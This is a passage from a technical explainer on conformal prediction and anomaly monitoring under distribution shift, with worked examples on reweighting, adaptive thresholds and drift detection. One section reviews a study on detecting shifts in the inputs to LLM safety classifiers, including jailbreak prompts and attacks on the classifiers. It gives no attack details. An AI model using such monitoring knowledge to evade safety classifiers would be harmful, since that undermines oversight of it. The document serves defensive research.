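Sharma and Dutta also tried adjusting the scores using unlabelled drawings, which restored average coverage to 89 or 90 percent but left the worst class at zero. Raising the target to 99.9 percent lifted coverage of CLIP's worst class to only 31 percent, with prediction sets that contained 453 of the 1,000 classes. Of the fixes they tested, only calibrating each class on labelled drawings substantially helped the worst classes, raising the minimum coverage to 75 percent. That requires labelled drawings from all 1,000 classes,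 which someone who adopts a ready-made classifier probably does not have.

### Audited conformal prediction

A smaller number of new labels can still restore average coverage and may improve coverage where the old model is weakest. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, propose a method for this that leaves the old model unchanged:

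1. Collect a small labelled sample under the new conditions and split it at random into two parts.
2. Run the old model on the first part and note where its predictions are right. Train a second model, the *audit model*, to predict this from the inputs and from signs such as the old model's confidence.
3. Use the audit model's estimates to correct the old model's probabilities.
4. Calibrate the corrected probabilities on the second part of the sample.

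Suppose the lender's old model gives an applicant a 95 percent chance of repaying, but the audit model estimates that the old model is now right only 60 percent of the time for similar applicants. The corrected probabilities are 60 percent for repayment and 40 percent for default, so a prediction set with 90 percent target coverage will probably include both outcomes. For applicants whose outcomes the old model still predicts accurately, the set can contain a single outcome.

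The coverage guarantee comes from the fourth step. The second part of the sample is exchangeable with new applicants, so average coverage is at least 90 percent even if the audit model is poor. Calibrating the old model on new labels without an audit would give the same guarantee, but the audit can improve coverage for applicants for whom the old model now performs badly.

A second version of the method keeps the old model's scores and uses the audit model only to define groups. The lender could require 90 percent coverage separately for applicants on whom the old model is probably reliable and for those on whom it probably isn't. The guarantee holds for the groups the audit model defines. For groups defined by the old model's true reliability, which nobody knows exactly, the guarantee weakens as the audit model puts more applicants in the wrong group.

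The method makes no assumption about how the old and new conditions differ, but the labelled sample has to represent future applicants. The lender would struggle to meet this condition because its labels are late and incomplete. The grid operator gets new labels every day but needs enough of them for both parts. If the operator splits 200 new days equally, the 100 days left for calibration cannot produce a p-value below 1/101, and they will also go out of date if demand keeps drifting.

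## Reweighting the calibration data

Audited conformal prediction needs outcomes from the new conditions, and the lender would have to wait two years for them. If the mix of applicants is all that has changed, the lender can reuse its old outcomes. Old files count for more in the p-value if they resemble today's applicants, and for less if they are of a kind that has become rare. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed which weights keep the guarantee.

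The right weight is the *density ratio*, which is how much more likely an input is in deployment than in the calibration data. Suppose a tenth of the grid operator's calibration days were stormy, but three tenths of this year's days are. A stormy day then has a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and a calm day has a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The weighted p-value adds up weights where the ordinary one counts scores:

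p = (weight of the new observation + total weight of calibration observations with scores at least as large) / (weight of the new observation + total weight of all calibration observations).

With 90 calm and 9 stormy calibration days, the calibration weights add up to 97. Suppose the forecast for a new stormy day is off by 450 megawatts, and three calibration errors are at least that large, all from stormy days. The ordinary p-value is 0.04, but the weighted one is (3 + 9)/(3 + 97) = 0.12, so an operator with a threshold of 0.05 would no longer flag the day.

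The operator could also use group-wise calibration and rank stormy days only against other stormy days. The guarantee would then hold under any change in the mix of weather, but with nine stormy days the p-value could never fall below 0.1. The weighted p-value can fall to 0.03, but its guarantee holds only on average over this year's mix, so stormy days may still cause more than their share of the false alarms.

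### Why the weights work

Suppose again that we know all 100 days and their errors, but not which day is the new one. With this shift, each stormy day is 3.9 times as likely to be the new one as each calm day. The errors don't change these odds, because their distribution for a given kind of weather is the same as before. Each day's share of the total weight therefore equals the probability that it is the new day.

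The rest of the proof resembles the unweighted one. We consider the group of days in the pool whose weighted p-values would be t or less. The p-value of the day with the smallest error in this group is the share of the total weight on all days with errors at least as large. Those days include the whole group, so the group's share is at most t, and so is the probability that the new day belongs to it.

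The result holds for any number of calibration days, as long as the ratio is correct, but it can be very cautious. Tibshirani and colleagues note that weighting removes the usual limit on how far the false alarm rate can fall below the threshold, because a single observation may have much of the total weight.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the same argument covers any shift whose density ratio is known. In a label shift, the weight depends on the outcome, so the clinic would weight each old patient by how much more common that patient's diagnosis has become. It does not yet know a new patient's diagnosis, so it builds the prediction set by trying each possible diagnosis with the corresponding weight. In a concept shift, the ratio depends on the input and the outcome together, and estimating it would generally require labelled data from the new conditions.

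### Estimating the density ratio

The operator rarely knows the density ratio but can estimate it with a classifier, without needing outcomes. The lender labels its calibration files "old" and a sample of recent applications "new", then trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a file a 75 percent chance of being new, the odds are 0.75/0.25, so its weight is 3. Doubling the number of new files in the training data would roughly double all the odds, but the p-value would stay the same because a common factor cancels out.

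Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five input variables. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test data and aimed for 90 percent coverage. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal intervals had an average coverage of 82.2 percent. Weighting with the true ratio raised coverage to 90.8 percent, and weights estimated by logistic regression and random forest both gave 91.0 percent. When there was no shift, the estimated weights did little harm.

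The test favoured logistic regression because the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. The random forest sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of being new, which would have made the input's weight infinite, so the researchers limited the forest's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

Ratios are much harder to estimate when inputs have thousands of variables, but knowing the cause of the shift can help. If the lender's advertising at universities changed only the share of students, and students' files look the same as before, the lender needs only two weights, one for students and one for everyone else. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest the same approach for medical data, where a change in patients' ancestry may account for a change in thousands of genetic measurements.

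Reweighting can also hide anomalies from a monitor that looks for them in the inputs. If a wave of fraud reaches the bank and the classifier uses every detail of the payments, it may learn that fraudulent-looking payments have become common and give them large weights. Their p-values would then rise, and the bank would miss the fraud. In *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2023) describe a version that allows only chosen features to shift and tests whether the rest of the observation is normal given those features. The bank could allow for a change in its customers' ages while still testing whether a payment is unusual for a customer of that age. Sometimes the weights are known by design, for example when a bank includes extra women in its reference set to balance it.

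### When weighting cannot help

The method requires the relation between input and outcome to stay the same. If higher interest rates make defaults more common but the same kinds of people apply for loans, every density ratio is 1. The weighted p-value then equals the ordinary one, so weighting does not correct for the change. This limitation is useful in sequential tests, which can include the weights so that they react to a concept shift but not to a change in the inputs.

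Deployment inputs must also lie within the range of the calibration data. If the lender starts accepting 18-year-olds and nobody in its calibration set was under 21, no reweighting of the old files can represent them. Hennhöfer and colleagues therefore describe weighting as a remedy for covariate shift with overlap. Even where the ranges overlap, a few calibration points may have to represent a large part of the new data.

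### What weighting costs

The smallest possible weighted p-value is the new observation's share of the total weight. Suppose all 99 calibration weights are 1, but the new day's weather is 20 times as common now as it was during calibration, so the new day has a weight of 20. Its p-value cannot fall below 20/119, or about 0.17, however large the error, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.05 would never flag such a day.

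The monitor therefore has the least power on the inputs that the calibration data represent worst, and these may well be the inputs where the model is most likely to fail. A new day with a weight of 20 can reach a p-value of 0.05 only if the calibration weights add up to at least 380, and 0.01 only if they add up to at least 1,980. True density ratios average 1 over the calibration distribution, so these totals require about 380 and 1,980 calibration days. Lowering the new day's weight to 1 would bring the minimum p-value back to 0.01, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

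Randomising the p-value does not solve the problem. If the new error is larger than all 99 calibration errors, the randomised p-value is a random number between 0 and 0.17, so it falls below 0.05 about 30 percent of the time, however large the error is. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) studies this trade-off between p-values that are too coarse and too random, and proposes fitting a smooth curve to the weighted scores. This allows small p-values but, like the unweighted version, gives up the finite-sample guarantee.

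Unequal weights also make the result depend more on which points happen to be in the calibration set. A common measure of this is the *effective sample size*, the squared sum of the calibration weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of calibration points when all weights are equal. For the 90 calm and 9 stormy days, it is about 69. If one day had a weight of 50 and the other 98 had weights of 1, it would be about 8.

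In the wing experiment, coverage varied more from split to split with weights than without them. Tibshirani and colleagues found almost the same variation when they ran the unweighted method on unshifted data with the number of calibration points reduced to the effective sample size. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) likewise describes the loss of reliability as a trade-off for the correction.

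The effective sample size leaves out the weight of the new observation, so it cannot replace a check of the smallest possible p-value. In the example with 99 calibration weights of 1, the effective sample size is 99, the maximum, yet the new day's p-value cannot fall below 0.17.

### Weights that decay with age

An operator who expects drift but cannot describe it may prefer to give recent data more weight. A simple rule is to give today a weight of 1, yesterday 0.99, the day before 0.99², and so on, so that a day's weight halves in about 69 days. Unlike density ratios, these weights do not depend on the inputs, so the operator does not need a classifier or an assumption about which kind of shift will occur.

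If the data are exchangeable, the usual guarantee still holds, provided the operator fixes the weights in advance and gives no old observation more weight than the new one. Under drift, the weights reduce how much old scores contribute to the total variation bound. Weights learned from the stream need a separate justification.

With a decay of 0.99 and an unlimited record, the weights add up to 100, including the new day's. No p-value can therefore fall below 0.01, however long the operator keeps records. Discounting old data faster makes the p-values coarser. A decay of 0.9 raises the minimum to 0.1, and a decay of 0.999 lowers it to 0.001.

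The alternative is to drop old data and weight the rest equally. The table compares a decay of 0.99 with a window of the latest 199 days. The figures for gradual drift again assume that the days are independent and that the distance between two days' errors grows by at most 0.0001 per day of separation.

| | Decay of 0.99 | Latest 199 days |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 199 | 199 |
| Smallest possible p-value | 0.01 | 0.005 |
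| Most that gradual drift can add to the false alarm rate | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Weight on outdated scores 30 days after an abrupt change | 73% | 85% |
| Weight on outdated scores 199 days after an abrupt change | 13% | 0% |

The window allows smaller p-values and eventually drops all data from the old conditions, while the decaying weights adapt sooner after an abrupt change. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) combines the two by applying decaying weights within a rolling window of forecast errors.

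Barber and colleagues found that decaying weights made intervals slightly wider and more variable when the data did not drift. In their simulations with drift, the weighted intervals were wider than the unweighted ones, which had been too narrow to reach the target coverage. Weighting the calibration scores corrects the threshold for an outdated model but does not improve its forecasts. When Barber and colleagues also gave recent data more weight in training the model, the intervals became narrower than the unweighted ones and still reached the target.

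### False discoveries with weighted p-values

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate with ordinary conformal p-values because these p-values are positively dependent. Weighting can break this positive dependence, since whatever lowers one weighted p-value can raise another.

Suppose the operator's calibration set happens to contain 19 stormy and 80 calm days instead of 9 and 90. The total weight is then higher, because stormy days have larger weights. If a new calm day has a larger error than every calibration day, its p-value drops from 0.0080 to 0.0065. If its error is instead larger than on all the calm calibration days but smaller than on all the stormy ones, its p-value rises from 0.28 to 0.48. Without weights, the first p-value would be 0.01 with either calibration set.

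Jin and Candès prove that positive dependence can fail in this way. It is likely to fail when the inputs that have become more common are also those with larger errors, which is the situation in which an unweighted monitor raises too many false alarms. They propose a procedure called *weighted conformalized selection*. For m new observations and a target false discovery rate of α, it has four steps:

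1. Compute a weighted p-value for each new observation.
2. For each new observation j, recompute the p-values of the others as if j belonged to the calibration set. Set j's own p-value to zero, run the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and count how many observations it flags, including j. Call this number R.
3. Make j a candidate if its original p-value is at most αR/m.
4. Remove some of the candidates, usually with the help of random numbers, and flag the rest.

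In the second step, j's limit depends on the pool made up of j and the calibration set, but not on which member of the pool is j. If j is normal, the weights still give the probability that each member is j, so the chance that j's p-value falls within its limit is at most the limit. The fourth step is necessary because each observation has its own R. A payment's limit might be calculated for ten alarms when there are only four candidates, and fewer false alarms are acceptable among four alarms than among ten.

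The procedure controls the false discovery rate for any sample size if the weights are correct. If each estimated weight is within a factor of γ of the true one, the false discovery rate is at most about γ² times the target. For example, if the target is 10 percent and the weights are wrong by up to a factor of 1.2, the rate is at most about 14.4 percent.

In practice, the ordinary procedure may do as well. It kept the false discovery rate under the target in all of Jin and Candès's experiments, and they prove that it does so in the limit of large calibration sets when the weights are bounded. On records of a bank's marketing calls, where the rare successful calls served as anomalies, the two procedures disagreed on at most five of about 3,700 decisions. The version of the fourth step that uses no random numbers sometimes flagged nothing. The nonconform package uses weighted conformalized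 selection automatically when the user supplies a way to estimate weights.

### A test on safety classifiers

Safety classifiers label prompts to a language model as harmful or harmless. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether a monitor could detect a change in the prompts and then restore coverage by reweighting. The study covered two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two based on large language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

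Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 mostly harmful ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The monitor compared the distribution of the latest 100 or 200 classifier scores with that of an initial sample. Four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 repetitions gave 800 configurations.

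The monitor detected the shift in 86.8 percent of configurations. A detection counted only if the monitor raised no alarm before the shift or on a matching stream without one. It eventually raised an alarm in every configuration, so all the failures were due to false alarms. With the shorter window, the average detection delay was 39.7 prompts. The delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift, and averaged 94 prompts for Llama Guard when the new prompts mixed languages. Leong also tested attacks on the classifiers themselves and found that comparing two classifiers' scores exposed many of the attacks, but not all.

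A switch from harmless to mostly harmful prompts is a large change, so these figures are weak evidence about subtler drift. The monitor was also sensitive to variety among harmless prompts. When Leong added ordinary conversations, creative writing and code to the harmless set, the false alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent.

To repair the coverage, Leong estimated density ratios by logistic regression on each classifier's internal features and limited them to between 0.1 and 10. The calibration set had 300 prompts and the target coverage was 90 percent. The table shows the results for paraphrased prompts.

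| Classifier | Coverage lost to the shift | Coverage regained by weighting | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 51.5 points | 39.0 points | 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 51.5 points | 0.5 points | 300 |
| Llama Guard | 71.5 points | 1.5 points | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 72.5 points | 0.5 points | 300 |

Weighting raised DeBERTa's coverage from 39.5 to 78.5 percent, still below the target. It had almost no effect for the other three classifiers. The logistic regression separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, so every calibration prompt got the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights give the largest possible effective sample size, so it was 300 even though the correction had failed.

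Leong's method also gave each new prompt a fixed weight of 1 instead of its own density ratio, so the coverage guarantee does not apply. With its own ratio, a prompt that was certain to be new would have had the maximum weight of 10, and the calibration set had a total weight of 30. The prompt's p-value would have been at least 10/40, or 0.25, so a prediction set with 90 percent target coverage would have been valid but useless, because it would have contained both labels.

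Leong tried reducing the features to 32 dimensions with PCA before estimating the ratio, but only on the jailbreak prompts. Coverage rose from 55.5 to 88.5 percent for Llama Guard and from 69.0 to 89.5 percent for ShieldGemma. The estimate failed again for ShieldGemma with 64 dimensions, and for both models with 128.

The classifier can separate old and new inputs perfectly because they don't overlap or because it has overfit. Leong split Text-Moderation's harmless prompts at random into "old" and "new" groups, so there was no shift to find. The logistic regression still told the groups apart with 94 percent accuracy on its training data, but it did little better than guessing on other prompts. An operator can catch this overfitting by testing the classifier on held-out data. If it separates that data perfectly too, the old and new inputs probably don't overlap, and dropping dimensions may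 only hide the difference.

It is unclear how useful the regained coverage is. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful, so the change was not a pure covariate shift. A prediction set that contains both labels always includes the right one, so part of the improvement may come from sets that no longer distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Leong did not measure how often the weighted sets contained both labels.

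## Updating the monitor as data arrive

Reweighting depends on a guess about how conditions have changed. An operator who soon learns the outcome of each forecast can avoid guessing by widening the intervals after a miss and narrowing them after a hit. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) turned this idea into a method whose guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even one an adversary picks.

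### Adaptive conformal inference

Suppose the grid operator wants 90 percent coverage, so the target error rate α is 0.1. On day t the operator builds the interval with a working value αₜ in place of α, starting from α₁ = 0.1. When the true demand arrives, the operator computes the next value:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if demand fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is a small step size. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. The changes cancel when one day in ten is a miss. Since demand falls outside the interval exactly when the day's p-value is at most αₜ, the same rule can adjust a monitor's alarm threshold.

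The proof of the guarantee first shows that αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If αₜ is negative, the interval is unlimited, so the day must be a hit and αₜ rises. This means αₜ can only become negative in a single step from 0 or above, and every step is smaller than γ, so it never reaches −γ. Likewise, if αₜ is above 1, the interval is empty, so the day must be a miss and αₜ falls.

Adding up the updates over T days gives

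αₜ at the end = α₁ + γ(αT − number of misses).

Rearranging this, the share of misses differs from α by exactly (α₁ − final αₜ)/(γT). The final αₜ cannot leave its range, so the difference is at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The argument works because misses lower αₜ, hits raise it, and αₜ stays within a bounded range. It does not use a probability distribution.

For 1,000 days and a target of 10 percent, the bound is 18.1 percentage points at γ = 0.005, the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, and 1.9 points at γ = 0.05. The first bound is wide mainly because it also covers having too few misses. Because αₜ starts at 0.1, it has little room to fall, so the same equation limits the share of misses to 12.1 percent with the small step and 10.3 percent with the large one. With the small step, the two-sided bound takes 18,100 days, or about 50 years, to shrink to 1 point.

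A larger step size γ tightens the bound but makes the intervals erratic. At γ = 0.05, three misses in a row lower αₜ from 0.1 to −0.035. With 99 calibration errors, no p-value can be below 0.01, so the monitor cannot raise another alarm until αₜ climbs back to 0.01 nine days later.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on stock price volatility, refitting the forecasting model every day. Of 12 stocks, they chose to show four on which a fixed α clearly failed. For Fannie Mae, the fixed-α intervals missed the surge in volatility during the 2008 financial crisis. On all four stocks, the adaptive method's coverage over 500-day stretches varied around 90 percent no more than chance alone would produce. They also replayed the 2020 US presidential election, predicting Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties that reported from east to west. Coverage with a fixed α dropped sharply when the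 count reached a new time zone, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90 percent.

### What the long-run guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to average coverage over time, so it can hold even if there are too many misses in winter and too few in summer. The choice of score can affect how large these swings are. In the stock experiment, Gibbs and Candès divided each forecast error by the predicted volatility. When they used the raw error instead, coverage swung much more widely around 90 percent, even though the long-run guarantee applies to both scores.

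A method can meet the coverage guarantee without even looking at the data. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes one as a baseline, the Trivial Predictor. For 90 percent coverage, it repeatedly outputs nine unlimited intervals followed by an empty one, so its coverage is exactly 90 percent at the end of every cycle. As a monitor, it would raise an alarm every tenth day and miss any fault on the other nine.

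The guarantee also requires an outcome at every step, and Gibbs and Candès list delayed outcomes among the open problems. The lender could skip the update to αₜ when it doesn't learn whether an applicant defaulted, but the guarantee would then cover only the applicants whose outcomes it learns. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) studies a rule of this kind and needs extra assumptions to guarantee long-run coverage.

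An anomaly detector that scores only inputs can be updated without waiting for labels, because the update depends only on whether the detector raised an alarm. But the update then counts every alarm as an error, including alarms caused by real anomalies.

### Later methods

Much of the later work deals with the step size. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès adapt it to the data and bound the error over shorter periods. Their earlier result of this kind required a known amount of drift, a particular model of how the data arise and a forecaster that is never refitted. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) aims for good performance over every stretch of time, not only from the start. It measures performance by a loss that penalises thresholds that are too high or too low, but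 a low loss does not by itself guarantee coverage.

Other methods update the score cutoff directly, for example by raising it some number of megawatts after a miss. One of them, conformal PID control, borrows from the controllers that keep a machine at a set speed. It reacts to the latest miss, the accumulated excess of misses and a forecast of where the scores are heading. Methods of this kind can also shrink their steps over time. The cutoff can then settle at the right value if the data are independent draws from one distribution, whereas with a constant step it never stops moving.

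Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that some of this fluctuation is unavoidable. Suppose nothing has changed and an ideal monitor flags each day with a probability of exactly 10 percent, independently of the others. Over 10,000 days, its number of alarms has a standard deviation of 30. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.05 keeps the number of alarms between 19 below and 3 above the target, however long it runs. It has to keep departing from the ideal intervals to stay within these limits.

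Any method with limits this tight has the same problem, even if it knows the true distribution. But if the permitted deviation in the count grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of days, enforcing the limit adds at most a constant multiple of the unavoidable error from estimating the cutoff from data. Gui and colleagues achieve this with ordinary split conformal intervals. They substitute an unlimited interval only when a miss would break the limit, and an empty one only when a hit would. In simulations of 250,000 steps, their intervals stayed closer to the ideal ones than those from adaptive conformal inference with shrinking step sizes and the same long-run guarantee.

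*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) replaces the long-run average with a stricter measure. It adds up the absolute gap each day between the target and the probability of coverage given everything before that day, so too much coverage on one day can't make up for too little on another. The Trivial Predictor has a gap of 10 points on nine days out of ten and 90 points on the tenth, so its average gap is 18 points even though its long-run coverage is exactly on target.

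Their method, DriftOCP, leaves the cutoff alone until there is evidence of drift:

1. Set the cutoff from the previous block of data and use it for the next block, which is three times as long.
2. After each outcome, look back over every stretch of the current block that ends today. Compare the number of misses with the expected number and divide the difference by the square root of the stretch's length.
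3. If any result exceeds a limit, declare drift and start again with a block of three observations.

For example, 25 misses in 100 days instead of the expected 10 give a result of 1.5. Without drift, the result would have a standard deviation of 0.3. Checking every recent stretch matters because, in a single running total, too few misses in summer could cancel out too many in spring.

If the data are independent and the score is learned from separate training data, the sum of the gaps over T days with N abrupt changes grows like √((N + 1)T), apart from logarithmic factors. With three changes in 10,000 days, the sum is 200, or an average of 2 percentage points a day, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Liang and colleagues prove that no method that sets its cutoff from past scores can achieve a slower growth rate in the worst case. They obtain a similar result for gradual drift.

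The restart limit in the proof is far too high for practical monitoring. At a target of 10 percent, even an unbroken run of misses could not trigger a restart during the first 9,840 observations. Using the method on daily data requires a much lower limit, to which the proof does not apply.

### Alarms at a fixed rate

All these methods are designed to keep prediction intervals correct when conditions change, whatever the cause. The aims of prediction and monitoring conflict here. *AdaptNC* (2026), for example, adapts both the score and the threshold for robots, and its tests include sensor degradation. When a robot's sensor degrades, a wider prediction region helps the robot avoid a moving person, but a maintenance team wants to know that the sensor is degrading.

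A monitor with a fixed calibration set raises fewer alarms if the forecasts improve. Adaptive conformal inference instead increases its significance level until alarms return to the target rate, so even a healthy system keeps triggering them.

The same target also limits real alarms. If a machine is faulty in 15 percent of hours, a monitor that flags 5 percent of all hours can flag at most a third of the faulty ones, however obvious the faults are. A conformal threshold normally limits only false alarms, but this rule limits all alarms because it has no way to separate false ones from real ones.

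### A sensor that stays broken

Suppose a sensor fails permanently, so every hourly forecast error is now larger than any in the original calibration set. We can compare three monitors, each with 99 calibration errors and a target of 5 percent. The first keeps its calibration set and threshold fixed. The second keeps its calibration set fixed but updates the threshold by adaptive conformal inference, with γ = 0.005. The third keeps its threshold fixed but always calibrates on the latest 99 errors.

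With the original calibration set, every faulty hour has a p-value of 0.01. The second monitor's threshold starts at 0.05 and drops by 0.00475 with each alarm. After nine alarms it is 0.00725, too low for another. It then rises by 0.00025 an hour until it reaches 0.01, when the monitor raises another alarm and the threshold drops again. From then on, the monitor raises an alarm every 20 hours, which is its target rate for a healthy sensor.

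The third monitor starts comparing faulty errors with one another. If these errors vary independently around their new level, each of the first five hours is certain to raise an alarm, but the probability of an alarm falls to 50 percent by the tenth hour and is back to 5 percent by the hundredth. The table shows the number of alarms, which for the third monitor is an average.

| Time since the failure | Everything fixed | Adaptive threshold | Latest 99 errors |
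|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 hours | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First 20 hours | 20 | 9 | 11.6 |
| First 100 hours | 100 | 13 | 19.5 |
| Next 100 hours | 100 | 5 | 5 |

Neither adaptive monitor's alarm log looks unusual during the second hundred hours. Both monitors also remain less sensitive after a repair. The second monitor needs at least 160 hours to bring its threshold back to 0.05. For 95 hours, until most of the faulty errors have left its calibration set, the third monitor cannot flag a new fault that is milder than the old one. Weights that decay with age would have a similar effect, because they also shift the comparison towards recent errors.

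The fixed monitor makes the fault obvious, which *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) presents as an advantage of fixed calibration. If a system's behaviour shifts, more scores exceed the threshold and the change stays visible. But the fixed monitor would react the same way to a harmless change, such as a new production schedule. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) notes that after a shift, every point looks anomalous until someone rebuilds the training and calibration sets from new data. Kim, Park and Choo call the underlying difficulty the "new normal problem" and argue that it is common in work on time series.

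One possible safeguard is to recalibrate only on observations that the monitor classifies as normal, as the network monitor in *Adaptive NAD* (2024) does. This excludes obvious faults from the calibration data, but also harmless changes that look like faults. A slow fault can still get in if each step is small enough to pass. The rule also creates false alarms, just as deleting the highest calibration scores does. If the monitor discards the 5 percent of normal errors that it flags, the false alarm rate rises to about 9.75 percent, and to about 14 percent after another round.

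Extra information about the system helps more. *TARD* (2025), a method for detecting industrial faults, separates control variables from sensor measurements when it adapts to new conditions. For example, if a pump vibrates more after an operator raises its speed setting, the setting explains the change. If the vibration rises at the same setting, a fault is more likely. This depends on the control variables recording the changes that matter. A worn bearing and a thicker liquid, for instance, might both cause vibration without any change in the settings.

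### W1-ACAS

Conformal anomaly detectors that recalibrate on recent data have existed since at least 2016, when one was among the top three in a competition run by the company Numenta. *Conformal k-NN Anomaly Detector for Univariate Data Streams* (2017) describes this detector, which scores the latest stretch of a signal by its average distance to the most similar stretches in a sliding training window. It then ranks that score against a queue of recent scores, dropping the oldest as each new one arrives.

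In Numenta's scoring system, a perfect detector gets 100 and one that never raises an alarm gets 0. With one choice of settings, the conformal detector scored −34.0 because it raised so many false alarms. Adding a rule that held the detector's output steady for a while after each alarm raised the score to 56.8. Replacing the p-values with a cruder scale, computed from the same distances, gave 54.9 with that rule, so most of the improvement came from suppressing repeated alarms. With other settings and without the rule, however, the p-values scored 53.8 and the cruder scale scored −291.

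Martinez Gil and colleagues at IBM Research presented a more elaborate successor, W1-ACAS, in April 2026. It uses a *time series foundation model*, a forecaster trained in advance on many signals that can predict a new one without further training. The method has four steps:

1. At each time step, forecast the next 15 values from the previous 52. Each new observation then has 15 earlier forecasts, made 1 to 15 steps ahead, and therefore 15 absolute errors.
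2. For each of the 15 horizons, compute a weighted p-value by comparing the new error with past errors at the same horizon.
3. After every ten observations, adjust the weights so that the latest p-values move closer to a uniform distribution.
4. Take the median of the 15 p-values as the anomaly score.

In the third step, the method checks whether recent p-values are uniform, as they should be if nothing is wrong. It sorts the ten latest p-values and measures their average distance from a uniform spread, which is the 1-Wasserstein distance (the W1 in the method's name). If the p-values are too small, it gives more weight to past errors larger than the new ones and less to smaller ones. Each weight applies to a position in the past, such as 24 steps ago, so the method can learn that errors at the same time of day are similar. It also keeps the total weight of past errors at 99 or more, so that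 p-values can fall to about 0.01.

The total variation bound does not cover weights computed from the stream, and taking the median loosens the guarantee further. Even if all 15 p-values were valid, the probability that at least eight are below a threshold could be up to 1.875 times the threshold, depending on how the p-values are related, though it would be almost zero if they were independent. The evidence for the method's calibration is therefore mainly experimental.

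In simulations of signals that drifted or jumped, W1-ACAS produced p-values closer to the true ones than those computed from the latest 2,000 errors or from a fixed set of 100. The simulations contained harmless shifts but no faults, so they tested only whether the method adapts.

### Results on real signals

Martinez Gil and colleagues then compared W1-ACAS with two simpler ways of using the same forecasts, on seven collections of real and artificial signals with labelled anomalies. The conformal baseline calibrates each horizon once, on data from before the test, and also takes the median. The Gaussian baseline fits a normal distribution to the average forecast error. The table shows the results with Chronos, one of the three foundation models tested.

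| | W1-ACAS | Fixed conformal | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.077 | 0.111 | 0.123 |
| Calibration error | 0.025 | 0.038 | 0.075 |
| Point-adjusted F1 | 0.912 | 0.863 | 0.716 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.355 | 0.310 | 0.265 |

The false positive rate is the measured false alarm rate, and the calibration error is its distance from the threshold. W1-ACAS does best on every row, but its advantage in the first two rows comes from a single collection, MSL, which contains telemetry from a Mars rover. The false positive rate there was 0.033 for W1-ACAS and 0.310 for the fixed conformal baseline. Each collection counts for a seventh of the average, so this difference contributes 0.040, more than the 0.034 gap between the two averages. Averaged over the other six collections, the fixed baseline had a slightly lower false positive rate and a slightly lower calibration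 error.

Martinez Gil and colleagues also used the labels to choose the thresholds. For each signal, they tried 63 thresholds and reported the results for the one with the best F1. An operator looking for unknown faults cannot do this, so the rate of 0.077 does not predict how many false alarms a user would get at a threshold of, say, 0.01. A separate plot of the false positive rate at small thresholds is more informative. It shows that, in most cases, W1-ACAS stayed below the intended rate or closer to it than the other methods did.

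Point-adjusted F1 deserves even more caution, because it counts a whole anomalous stretch as detected if the monitor flags any point in it. Suppose a fault lasts 200 hours and a monitor flags one of those hours, along with ten normal hours. Its ordinary F1 is about 0.01, but its point-adjusted F1 is 0.98. In a 10,000-hour record with one such fault, even a monitor that flags 1 percent of hours at random has an 87 percent chance of hitting the fault, and if it does, its point-adjusted F1 is typically about 0.80.

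The adjustment makes some sense if one alarm is enough to send an engineer to the machine. But it gives the same credit to a monitor that stops raising alarms after the first hour of a fault as to one that continues. Numenta's scoring has the same flaw, since only the earliest alarm in each anomalous period earns points. The area under the precision-recall curve counts every point separately and covers all thresholds. W1-ACAS still leads the baselines by that measure, but its score is 0.355, far below 0.912.

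Foundation models' forecasts may add less than the name suggests. *When Foundation Models Are One-Liners* critically examines five families of these models as anomaly detectors, including Chronos. Martinez Gil and colleagues combined W1-ACAS only with pretrained forecasters, so their benchmark does not show how well the method would work with a very simple forecast, such as repeating the last value.

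W1-ACAS can come to treat a lasting fault as normal in three ways. First, faulty errors enter the history with which it compares new ones. Second, the weight updates then give these errors more weight because doing so makes the latest p-values more uniform. Third, the forecaster can adapt. If a broken sensor jumps to a new level and the model immediately predicts that the level will continue, only forecasts from before the failure have large errors. By the ninth faulty reading, only seven of the 15 forecasts for that reading predate the failure, so the median no longer signals an anomaly even if the weights have not changed.

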